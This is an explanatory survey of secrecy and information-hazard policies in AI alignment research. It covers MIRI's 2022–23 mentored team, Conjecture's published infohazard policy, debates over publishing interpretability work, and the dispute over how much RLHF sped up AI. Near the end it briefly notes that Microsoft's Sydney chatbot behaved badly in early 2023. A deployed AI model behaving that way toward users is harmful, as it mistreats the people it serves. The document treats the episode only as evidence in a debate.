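Taylor liked MIRI in 2015 and 2016 and still thought in 2021 that working there had been good for her career. In a comment under her second post, she wrote that MIRI had published much less good research since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She had not seen the private research, and she acknowledged that disillusionment might have made her exaggerate the change.

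### One bubble for the 2022 team

The later team began with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa. James Lucassen, Thomas Larsen and Jeremy Gillen joined during 2023. Kwa described the project in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue in which some of his teammates also gave their views. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI system's capabilities may at some point carry over to new situations while its alignment does not. They gradually moved towards the more basic question of what an ideal goal-directed mind would look like.

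The rules sounded simpler than those Taylor remembered. The whole project was one information bubble, and its members could talk to each other within it. They could share their own ideas with outsiders when they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share anything that came from him.

In practice, nobody could easily say whose idea was whose. If Soares suggested an unusual way of thinking about agents and a researcher used it to find a flaw in an alignment proposal, the flaw would be the researcher's discovery, but explaining it might reveal how Soares thinks. Since the project's purpose was to learn how he thinks, almost everything the team produced was partly his. Kwa said that before sharing anything, they would have had to discuss at length which insights involved which ideas, and where those ideas had come from. This put them off sharing at all.

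A rule about documents would have been much easier to follow, because a researcher can tell whether a page of notes is confidential but can't list every thought the notes have influenced. This team's members were also junior, so a mistake would have been embarrassing as well as possibly dangerous, while keeping quiet had no immediate downside.

The team may also have understood the rule as stricter than Soares did. He later wrote that he had made the agreement with Hebbar, and that the others owed their confidentiality to Hebbar and his best judgement, not to Soares. He had tried to tell the whole team this several times, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected his own description, saying that Soares had demanded a veto in only a couple of cases but that the team had preferred to ask him. Taylor and Soares had disagreed in a similar way about the rule against asking. In 2019, too, Soares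 had to explain that MIRI did not want its nondisclosure policy to make researchers go through needless procedures. People who believe a mistake could help end the world tend to obey the strictest version of a rule they can imagine, so an organisation that wants a looser version has to write it down.

### What Soares would not tell the people he mentored

Even inside the bubble, Soares kept most of his detailed models to himself because he thought they were close to insights about capabilities. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that sharing them would have some benefit, but that the team could do good work without them if it was good at research. He also thought the team was so unlikely to succeed that the benefit did not justify the risk.

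The argument about low odds makes sense if the models were dangerous, but a mentor who withholds his best ideas from a team because it will probably fail makes failure more likely. Kwa thought full access would probably have made the project more successful, though he wasn't sure. He never heard some of Soares's reasons for expecting a sharp left turn, although he spent much of a year on a project that began as an attempt to understand it.

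One of Kwa's interviewers compared this with the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves wanted to divide the work so that few people understood the whole. Past MIRI employees had made a similar complaint about having to build a component without knowing what it was for. Kwa had heard such complaints too, but said his team's position was different because nobody had given it a component to build. It had to find its own approach to the problem from scratch, without the models that might have helped it decide where to look. Dividing a project works only if somebody understands the job well enough to divide it, and nobody understood alignment that well.

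Soares also met with the team infrequently, for about four hours a day in roughly one week out of six. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the team often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Kwa once asked what else he might usefully study, worked on and off for a few months on two ideas from that conversation, and then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

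Not all of this was due to secrecy. Barnett suspected that Soares avoided giving directions partly to see whether the team could find good ones on its own, and partly because he thought telling people what to do seldom works. Kwa found Soares hard to communicate with and was afraid to raise many disagreements with him. Other people described similar difficulties with Soares in the comments, and a moderator created a separate page for the argument, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*. Kwa thought the argument was distracting readers from subjects he cared about more, such as how rules about information hazards slow research.

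### Whether the team was too cautious

Kwa's team had feared that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for capabilities as well as alignment. If team members discussed their work with other alignment researchers, this mindset might spread and eventually reach OpenAI. Kwa concluded that the team had not had enough evidence to believe this.

When a reader called the belief extraordinary, Kwa replied that it was unlikely but not absurd. MIRI had, after all, invented logical induction and its own decision theory. He put the chance that the mindset was useful for capabilities at 15%. If it was useful, he thought there was a 15% chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if its members talked to many people without publishing. Earlier in the project, he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45%. Multiplying these figures gives the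 chance of a harmful leak, before rounding:

| Kwa's view of the mindset | Team is careful | Team talks to many people | Added by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% likely to be useful (earlier) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |
| 15% likely to be useful (September 2023) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |

The team had worried about a case where a big success was unlikely, but sharing its ideas carried a 15% chance of a large spillover whether or not it succeeded. In that case, the project could easily have done more harm than good. Kwa stressed that all his numbers were very rough, and that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims of this kind.

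The last column matters most for deciding whether to talk, because the team runs some risk even if it doesn't. Suppose a big success would do as much good as a large spillover would do harm. By Kwa's later figures, talking widely is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5.25 percentage points. A team that starts with a 3% chance would have to nearly triple it. So even by the lower estimate, an inexperienced team has some reason not to discuss its ideas with everyone.

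Fear of speeding up AI capabilities gives researchers much less reason to avoid consulting one trusted critic than to avoid publishing. Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's earlier secret research. Shlegeris pointed out problems with the research and with the team's account of how it would help. Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard these criticisms earlier. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left.

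If Shlegeris was right, this also weakens the case for secrecy, because capabilities researchers have little to gain from ideas much like those their field already has. The conversation is also the best example in these accounts of useful outside feedback, because it gave Kwa a good reason to stop the research. Shlegeris had been an insider, so the team could presumably have asked him in the first month with little risk of a leak.

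Kwa also thought the team's lack of progress should have changed the rules, because its ideas were probably not very dangerous while it was stuck, and more help would have been valuable. He suggested that such a team should work in public until it starts to produce impressive results and then go private, since it is unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. This would work for specific results, which a team can examine one at a time, but not for a dangerous mindset, which outsiders might already have picked up by the time the results became impressive. Soares said that most ideas fail and that he was not confident any of his worked. He thought only that some of them might speed up capabilities if he tried.

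### Disagreement within the team

Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, and he especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at the team's research and pointed out where it was going wrong. He agreed that the research had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought poor communication with Soares had made the work take about twice as long, but he did not blame the rules for that.

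Timing may explain some of Gillen's disagreement with Kwa. Gillen joined in May 2023, two months after Kwa had gone part-time, and so missed most of the confused early months. Barnett remembered a marked improvement around June, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted, although by then it was "too little, too late".

Gillen's example of a success also suggests that little of the work was dangerous. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version represented the world as a network of connected variables, so that the agent could replace part of the network with something more detailed and leave the goal unchanged. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix that, they found that the agent would have to predict its own future planning, a problem MIRI had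 published on years before. Gillen respected the older research more afterwards, but said the exercise had produced no insights new to other people.

Barnett's opinion of the project fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed by the results, but thought he had become much better at seeing why alignment proposals fail, and that nobody could get the same understanding from MIRI's publications alone. This favours the mentoring and, indirectly, counts against secrecy, since only a handful of people could benefit. He was also less pessimistic than MIRI about explaining its views to other alignment researchers.

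Hebbar wrote briefly and did not discuss the rules. He was still working on an idea from June 2023 that he said he would never have had without Soares. He added that a vague problem can depend on a particular intuition, so that one person understands it well enough to work on it but can't explain it to anyone else. If so, some of the team's ideas would have stayed with the people who had them even without the rules.

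Soares replied after skimming part of the dialogue. He said Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention. They settled on occasional meetings, and he gave it a "sad/grudging shot". He also said the hopes behind the project had not been his. His reluctance explains the meetings better than it explains the withheld models. The project was also a poor test of secrecy, because a reluctant mentor with six inexperienced researchers might have achieved little even if they had worked in the open. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, none of the early members had more than a year and a half of research experience. They also neglected some of the published work on older kinds of AI, although no rule prevented them from reading it.

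### Did closed rooms help people think?

In 2018 Soares argued that researchers think more freely in private because they don't have to worry about what others might do with their ideas. Neither Taylor nor any of the team members who wrote about 2022–23 reported this benefit. Taylor worried that she might do harm just by following certain lines of thought, the kind of fear that nondisclosure was supposed to relieve.

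But Soares was describing researchers who could talk freely among themselves and kept secrets only from outsiders. Under the rule Taylor remembered, secrecy also separated colleagues, and in 2022 it separated the mentor from his team. Researchers had the drawbacks of secrecy without being able to discuss everything with the people they worked with. Gillen's last months, when Soares discussed the team's work with it in detail, were probably the closest to what the announcement had promised, and Gillen was the happiest with the arrangement. But Soares was also giving more useful advice by then, so Gillen's praise may have had nothing to do with privacy.

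These are a few people's recollections, and those with complaints have more reason to write than those who were content. Most of MIRI's researchers, including the engineers on the main secret programme, have published nothing comparable. Some may have enjoyed the privacy Soares described, and others may have worse stories they promised not to tell. One of Kwa's interviewers said every conversation he'd had about such problems at MIRI came with so much confidentiality that he couldn't tell which changes would help.

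Confidentiality can also make it harder for researchers to argue in public. A commenter on *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, the post in which Evan Hubinger announced that his work would stay public, complained that people with confidential information can't give the true reasons for their beliefs. The commenter thought this made public discussion not worth the trouble for almost everyone involved. Kwa said in September 2023 that he worried less about sharing things now that a year of work had produced nothing impressive. He still left some things out of his description of how Soares approached research because he wasn't sure how much Soares would want him to share.

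## Conjecture's information-hazard policy of 2022

MIRI's researchers and Soares often remembered MIRI's secrecy rules differently. Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, wrote its own rules down in detail and published them on 29 July 2022. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company less than a year earlier to do alignment research on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also planned to build products, and its first turned speech into text. Investors put about $10 million into the company in 2022.

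Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built large language models and gave them away. In February 2022, EleutherAI released what it believed was the largest language model of its type that anyone could download. Five months later, Conjecture had one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company. The two positions are compatible because copying a kind of model that big companies already have may speed up AI much less than revealing a better way to train one.

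### What Conjecture wanted to hide

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applied only to information about capabilities that could make AGI arrive sooner, not to information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture was sure that some of its employees would work on hazardous projects, because it expected its alignment research to advance capabilities too.

Three of the policy's five examples were obvious: code, a new technique or a new theory that lets people train neural networks faster. The other two concerned techniques that others had already published. Employees were not to reveal that Conjecture had used such a technique to speed up training, or even that it was interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

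Conjecture also wanted to keep secrets from most of its own staff. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that all of them do. That rises to 74% if each has a 99% chance. If only five people know, and each has a 95% chance, it is 77%.

### Secret, private and public projects

Every project had one of three labels.

| Label | Who could know | How to tell someone new | How to relax the label |
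|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a list, including any outsiders | Ask the project leader, then give every member a chance to object | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as all of Conjecture | Check that the person's group is on the list, discuss the hazard, then notify colleagues | Every member agrees to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
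| Public | Anyone | Use ordinary discretion | Not needed |

Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Everyone who knew a secret had to agree in writing to each such exception, and anything else related to the project was secret. Conjecture admitted that the document was itself a small security risk, and told staff to share secret and private information aloud rather than in writing whenever they could.

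Conjecture labelled whole projects and collections of code rather than single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. This made some harmless information secret, but it would have spared Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI much of its trouble over whose idea was whose.

Leahy, the chief executive, was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Alfour and then Black were next in line. The coordinator settled disputes about who could learn a secret, and could veto a new person even when the whole team approved. If Conjecture worked on a secret or private project with another organisation, that organisation's coordinator also had access, and the two sides were supposed to agree on someone they both trusted to decide on changes to the project's label.

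Employees signed nondisclosure agreements. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including executives, would be fired immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, so that people would report them quickly.

Employees could say that they were on a secret project, but nothing more about it. If someone asked directly, they were supposed to say openly that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. Jessica Taylor remembered a stricter rule at MIRI, which forbade asking.

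Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another and talked mostly about work. It considered also giving people on secret projects some non-secret work, or letting them outline the project to a trusted friend for emotional support. It guaranteed neither, but two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

### Following one finding through the procedure

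Suppose a researcher on a public project is studying how a language model changes during training. She notices that one part of the model seems to do nothing for the first half of training. Leaving that part out until the second half might make training 10% cheaper.

She first has to decide how likely the shortcut is to work. If she thinks it is very unlikely to work and the observation would help alignment research, she can discuss it freely. If she has any doubt, she should speak privately to her project leader or to Leahy. They might start a separate secret project to test the shortcut and keep the original project public. Anyone could ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could show the case was complicated.

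The researcher, her project leader, one colleague and Leahy then go on the access list, and she moves her notes to a folder that only they can open. At a conference, a stranger describes almost the same shortcut. The researcher can ask how much progress the stranger has made, but she can't mention her own results, even if they may never meet again. Getting permission would take time, which Conjecture called "a feature and not a bug".

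If the shortcut fails and the group wants to publish the observation, everyone on the project, including Leahy, must first agree to move it from secret to private. They must then all agree to make it public and persuade a strong majority of the outside reviewers. If the shortcut works, the project stays secret. The company planned to review its policy and the access lists every quarter, but it did not require anyone to reconsider whether an old secret was still dangerous.

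One reader of the policy pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, a group of three will all agree 73% of the time, but a group of ten only 35% of the time. The larger group's secret is also more likely to have leaked already, so the rule makes release hardest when secrecy is probably least useful. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would hold up projects whenever a team wanted to consult someone new, and suggested that he commit to answering these requests quickly.

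### Why Conjecture published its rules

Conjecture wanted outsiders to hold it to account, and wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". It also hoped to make cooperation easier, since two organisations with similar rules can discuss sensitive work without negotiating from scratch who may hear what. Trust between them would rest mainly on reputation, because alignment was a small field and anyone who leaked a secret would find it hard to work in it again. Conjecture also wanted others to improve on its policy.

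The plan for cooperation depended on other groups adopting similar rules. Conjecture said that by mid-2023 many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to one like it.

### Comparison with MIRI's rule

Conjecture chose a label for each project when it began, so a public project needed no later decision to release its results. This is in principle a more open default than MIRI's, which was to withhold most new results unless somebody decided to release them. How open it is in practice depends largely on a clause under which any project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret, because almost any research on language models could fit that description.

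The two organisations also let different people decide what to release. By late 2019, MIRI researchers could publish a result without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it was obvious that they should. At Conjecture, the coordinator also had to agree before a secret project could become private, and outsiders had a say before a private project became public. The outsiders Conjecture was considering included Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Outside reviewers could have corrected an organisation's blind spots, including a habit of withholding too much, but they would never see a project that Leahy and the project's leader had labelled public at the start, or one whose members did not want to release it.

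Outsiders could not tell whether either organisation was following its rule. Conjecture's detailed policy made a breach somewhat easier to recognise, for example if the company published a faster training method. But they could not inspect the labels or the access documents, or learn how many harmless results the company was withholding. An active panel of reviewers would have been the best check, since its members could at least have said publicly that Conjecture was consulting them.

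### Little guidance on what is hazardous

One reader complained that Conjecture had written a procedure, when they wanted a policy that would help a researcher decide whether an idea is hazardous and why. Apart from giving five examples, Conjecture left that judgment to project leaders and the coordinator. Its instructions also conflict, so two careful employees could treat the same idea differently. A project that could "conceivably" advance capabilities should start as secret, but a researcher may openly discuss an idea that has a small chance of doing so.

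In 2022 Conjecture said it would return to the question after some months and write better guidelines for choosing labels. In September 2025 the *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on its website still had its original date and no such guidelines. Conjecture had removed the promise to write them and the names of possible outside reviewers, although the section on leaks still referred to a list of "Trusted Sources". Conjecture may have kept a fuller version for its staff, but the public one doesn't appear to have been reviewed every quarter for three years.

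### The interpretability research it published

Conjecture published a lot of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained neural network. One project, on the "polytope lens", studied how a network divides its possible internal states into regions and treats each region differently. Another used sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features. Conjecture researchers also applied singular value decomposition, a standard algebraic method, to the tables of numbers that make up a language model, hoping to find parts with a recognisable meaning. LessWrong's index of the company's posts, *Conjecture (org)*, includes Eric Winsor's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, about a step that rescales a network's internal signals.

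Some of this work was useful to others. One alignment researcher knew several independent researchers who had changed their research direction because of the posts on sparse autoencoders and singular value decomposition. They could not have read the results if Conjecture had shared them only within the company.

The policy includes no explanation of why these projects were public. Leahy and his colleagues may have thought that the projects were unlikely to advance capabilities, or that the benefits were worth the risk. Leahy later argued in a talk at MIT that interpretability of this kind would probably do more harm than good by default.

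### The 2023 critique and Conjecture's reply

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought its research was weak and its secrecy policy fairly standard, similar to how hedge funds separate their teams. Their main objection to the policy was that it concentrated power in the chief executive, Leahy. Only he could see all of the company's projects, so other employees might not know whether they were helping to make AI more dangerous. This criticism follows from the text of the policy, so it doesn't depend on who the critics were.

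The critics also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it. They noted that Leahy had changed his mind about releasing language models more than once. In 2019 he planned to publish a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, was persuaded to wait, and released it a week after OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment.

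The critics thought commercial pressure made another change more likely. They understood that investors owned about a third of the company, and believed that many of these investors had little interest in alignment. If a product succeeded, rivals might copy it using stronger models, and Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself or pay competitors for theirs. The critics also alleged, citing confidential sources, that Leahy emphasised products to investors and safety to researchers. But a reader who had talked to current and former staff had the impression that Leahy was direct with investors about his concern for safety.

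Conjecture called the assessment "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It agreed that its research output had been weak, but objected that the critics had attacked outdated plans and cited private conversations in too little detail for it to respond. It also accused them of using confidential discussions with funders. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material was public or their own opinion. Conjecture argued that people worried about a race to build AI should oppose OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were deliberately trying to build superintelligence. This argument may be a fair complaint about the critics' priorities, but it isn't a response to their point about Leahy's control over information.

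### Cognitive emulation and the end of the company

By then Conjecture had largely given up interpretability for "cognitive emulation", and many of its interpretability researchers had left. This meant building AI systems that work through a task in steps that resemble human thinking, so that people can follow and limit what the systems do. Conjecture withheld technical details under its policy, and readers who asked for a concrete research plan got no answer. The anonymous critics suggested showing the details to a few trusted alignment researchers, much as Larks had suggested that major donors read MIRI's secret work.

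Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, wrote that the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation and already working with its first business customers. He described it as "the AI businesses actually want to buy". Any unpublished method was therefore a possible commercial advantage as well as a possible hazard. The policy was supposed to cover only hazards, but an outsider could not tell whether the company was withholding a particular detail for safety or for commercial advantage.

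The company had about 20 staff in early 2024 and published a plan for "cognitive software" that December. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. In that role he was interviewed on the Modern CTO Podcast about whether banning superintelligence outright would be the safest course.

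Neither public version of the policy covers what should happen to secret projects if the company closes. Releasing a secret project requires the consent of the coordinator and everyone on the project, which is harder to get once they no longer work together.

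## The dispute over publishing interpretability and other alignment research

Understanding why a neural network produces its outputs may help people tell when it is deceiving them, but may also help them build a more capable one. Much other alignment research has the same drawback. Conjecture published its interpretability research, although its chief executive later argued that such work would probably do more harm than good. Other alignment researchers debated the problem publicly in 2023 and 2024, and a few people wanted to keep nearly all alignment research private.

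### Proposals to keep more research private

Nate Soares wrote in 2023 that he still supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. If researchers came to understand AI systems well enough to push the frontier of capabilities, he wanted them to share their findings only within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and he thought secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected any field good enough to make a real difference to safety to stumble on serious capability gains first, so it would have to go private before it succeeded.

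Soares admitted that he had no good solution, and said that people who wanted more secrecy should worry first about open capabilities research. His plan also leaves it unclear when the field should close, and a finding that convinces everyone to stop publishing may already be public by then. Some leading interpretability researchers work for the companies that build the most capable models. Admitting them to the network would require them to hide useful results from their colleagues, but excluding them would lose much of the field's talent. Conjecture's attempt to start similar cooperation had attracted no public followers by mid-2023.

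In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made a much broader request on LessWrong, asking people to discuss their ideas about AI only in private with alignment researchers they trusted, because Leake thought nearly any such idea could be hazardous. Since no system for such discussions existed, Leake advised people to keep their ideas to themselves and post about good reasoning instead.

Leake reasoned that alignment research has to finish before somebody builds superintelligence, so its speed matters only relative to the speed of capabilities research. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have far more money, so a published idea will usually help them more. Leake wrote that "differentially helping capabilities is just generally bad," and applied this even to small ideas and ideas already in circulation, because repeating an idea brings it to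 the attention of people who weren't thinking about it.

Leake was less strict in the comments, saying the post was meant to make people weigh the effects of publishing, which many never did. Leake also thought some research was usually good to publish, including decision theory, infra-Bayesianism and work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to make it adopt them. One reader objected that even infra-Bayesianism would contribute slightly to capabilities. A rule based on topics won't resolve much of the dispute if people who share Leake's worries can't agree on which topics are safe.

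Others would let the most worried person decide. Under a rule proposed on LessWrong, a researcher who hears an idea that a colleague considers an exfohazard (information that is dangerous if it spreads) should keep quiet about it until the researcher comes across it independently. A commenter suggested limiting the silence to the time the listener would have needed to find the idea alone, such as a week. This would make the rule less burdensome, but people are poor judges of what they would have thought of anyway. The rule's proposer also noticed that hearing an idea can steer someone into "rediscovering" it.

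### The case that secrecy had gone too far

In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* (2023), the LessWrong author 307th argued that alignment researchers had become paralysed by the fear of shortening timelines, the time left before AGI. 307th objected to individuals withdrawing on their own, for example by refusing to publish, because only worried people do this, which leaves AI development to those who worry less. 307th did not think that slowing AI down is always bad. Government limits could apply to everyone, whereas a voluntary pause agreed between companies could affect only those that worried about the risks.

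According to 307th, withholding alignment research has two main drawbacks. The people who build the most powerful systems can't use safety research they never see. Researchers also start to avoid the most promising topics, because working out how to build an aligned AGI involves working out how to build an AGI at all. 307th left readers to estimate how much time had been gained by withholding research and avoiding these topics, but thought the harm outweighed the benefit on almost any view of how valuable delay is.

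That last claim is too strong. 307th expected a slow takeoff, thought alignment would not be very hard, and believed most of the danger came from builders who neglected precautions. On those views, it is obviously good to give the big companies every safety result. Soares thought that losing two years of slow theoretical work could be fatal, so he would not accept the trade so easily.

The evidence of paralysis was also weak. 307th mostly quoted advice from Soares, MIRI and others, and did not show how many researchers followed it. By one count, AI safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The field as a whole was clearly not paralysed, though the smaller community that 307th had in mind may have been more hesitant.

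Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that people should decide case by case. He thought researchers should clearly withhold any idea that would be important if true and that anyone who builds AGI would have to discover. A researcher can keep thinking about such an idea privately and start discussing it once somebody else has published it. Until then, the only loss is whatever other alignment researchers would have done with it. The advice works less well if a company discovers the idea and keeps it to itself, because the researcher may then wait forever.

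Byrnes found these decisions stressful and expected never to know whether he had made them correctly, but he preferred them to a blanket policy. 307th thought that most people would do more good if they stopped considering timelines, because fear makes uncertain harms seem more likely than uncertain benefits. Byrnes would not go that far. He wrote that some actions bring AGI much closer for a trivial benefit, and that people can't identify them without considering how their actions affect timelines.

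Several people who replied to Leake doubted that alignment researchers had much to hide. One of them, leogao, argued that it is hard to come up with an idea that advances capabilities and even harder to get anyone to try it. Researchers at the big laboratories hear more ideas than they can test and don't know which ones work, so they ignore most of those that arrive without strong experimental evidence. Another commenter added that the frontier is far ahead of what outsiders can see, so they easily overestimate how new their ideas are. Someone too frightened to test or discuss an idea may never find out that it is useless. The same commenter still wanted people to think twice before publishing an inexpensive trick that they had shown to speed up training.

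This commenter also explained why secrecy might hurt alignment research more than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can make a change, train a model and see whether it predicts text better. People who study how an AI might come to deceive its developers have no comparable test for their theories, so they depend more on one another's criticism. This fits the experience of Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI, which heard its most useful criticism only near the end of the project.

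Another reply to Leake compared the number of researchers in each field. More than ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If safety researchers are about as good as capabilities researchers, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if they all switched to it full time. But if they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

The commenter made up the 50%, but the argument doesn't need a number that large. Suppose AGI is ten years away and safety researchers' published work accidentally speeds up capabilities by 1%, a tenth of what they could achieve if they tried. AGI then arrives about five weeks early, so safety researchers lose 1% of their time. Publishing is worthwhile if it makes safety research more than about 1% faster, and sharing results surely does more than that. But the calculation treats all researchers as average,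 and Leake's side can answer that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. The commenters knew of almost no capabilities insight that had come from alignment research, and one asked Leake to show some examples to a trusted third party. Two examples come up often in public.

### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

An induction head is a mechanism inside a transformer, the standard design for language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a symbol was followed by the letter f earlier, the induction head predicts another f when that symbol appears again. Researchers at Anthropic argued that induction heads and close variants of them account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, which is its ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text in its input without further training.

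*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this finding to improve the state-space model, a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary, which takes much less computation on long texts, but these models were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a model must recall what followed a special symbol. In the associative recall test, it must remember several pairs, so after reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2.

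| Score on each test (%) | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (earlier state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 (new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Transformer attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The failures suggested that the earlier models could not remember what came right after a particular event or compare words across the text. The new design, H3, has a part for each job. One component keeps the last few words in order, so the model can detect that "2" came just after "a". Another stores the "2" for the rest of the text. The model multiplies signals together to compare the current word with the earlier "a", and releases the "2" only when they match.

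Interpretability research therefore gave Fu and colleagues a test and a reason to take it seriously. They took the multiplication step from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation transformers need, and based the component that stores information for the rest of the text on S4D. They combined these with the component that keeps the last few words in order. They also wrote an algorithm, unrelated to induction heads, that made training faster.

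H3 was clearly better than earlier state-space models. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. A transformer scored 20.6, and H3 beat it only after Fu and colleagues put two layers of ordinary attention back into the model, which lowered its score to 19.6.

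But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so a design that had almost completely failed the induction-head test achieved about four-fifths of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer. The test helped a lot in building a model without attention, but it made only a small difference to the version that beat the transformer. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and these also did somewhat better than transformers of the same size. They could generate text up to 2.4 times as fast because of the running summary, not because of anything Anthropic discovered.

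Other researchers would probably have found the same weakness before long. The earlier state-space models also visibly struggled with associative recall, a task from a 2016 paper on neural networks by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The induction-head test made the problem much more obvious, and Anthropic's argument gave people a reason to care about it. If Anthropic had kept its work private, H3 might have arrived some months later, and researchers trying to understand transformers would have gone without one of the field's clearer results.

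### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human preferences, is a more serious example because it ended up in ChatGPT. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He wanted to build more ambitious alignment methods that also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought learning from such judgements was impractical. His team published its first results that year and later applied the method to language models, and some of its members then began preparing it for OpenAI's products.

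In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research. He thought imitation learning, where a model copies good examples written by people, works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

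Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and it came out before the public had noticed how good language models had become.

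Habryka and Christiano agreed more than they first thought. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised this by 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much time had been lost.

| Cause | Who estimated it | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
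| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least four to eight weeks. If each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, as in the invented example earlier, those weeks would add about 0.2 to 0.4 points, while a few days would add less than 0.05. Christiano called his own figures wild guesses, and Habryka's relied on an equally rough guess that money attracted by ChatGPT would hasten AGI three to five times as much as other spending on AI.

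Readers looked for better evidence in two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. One reader who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue. But both text-davinci models learned from human ratings, so comparing them shows what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback, and little about what human feedback adds to a model that has had none. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two.

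Habryka's other evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. But a reader noticed that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Another suggestion in the thread was that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones. That seems plausible, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers.

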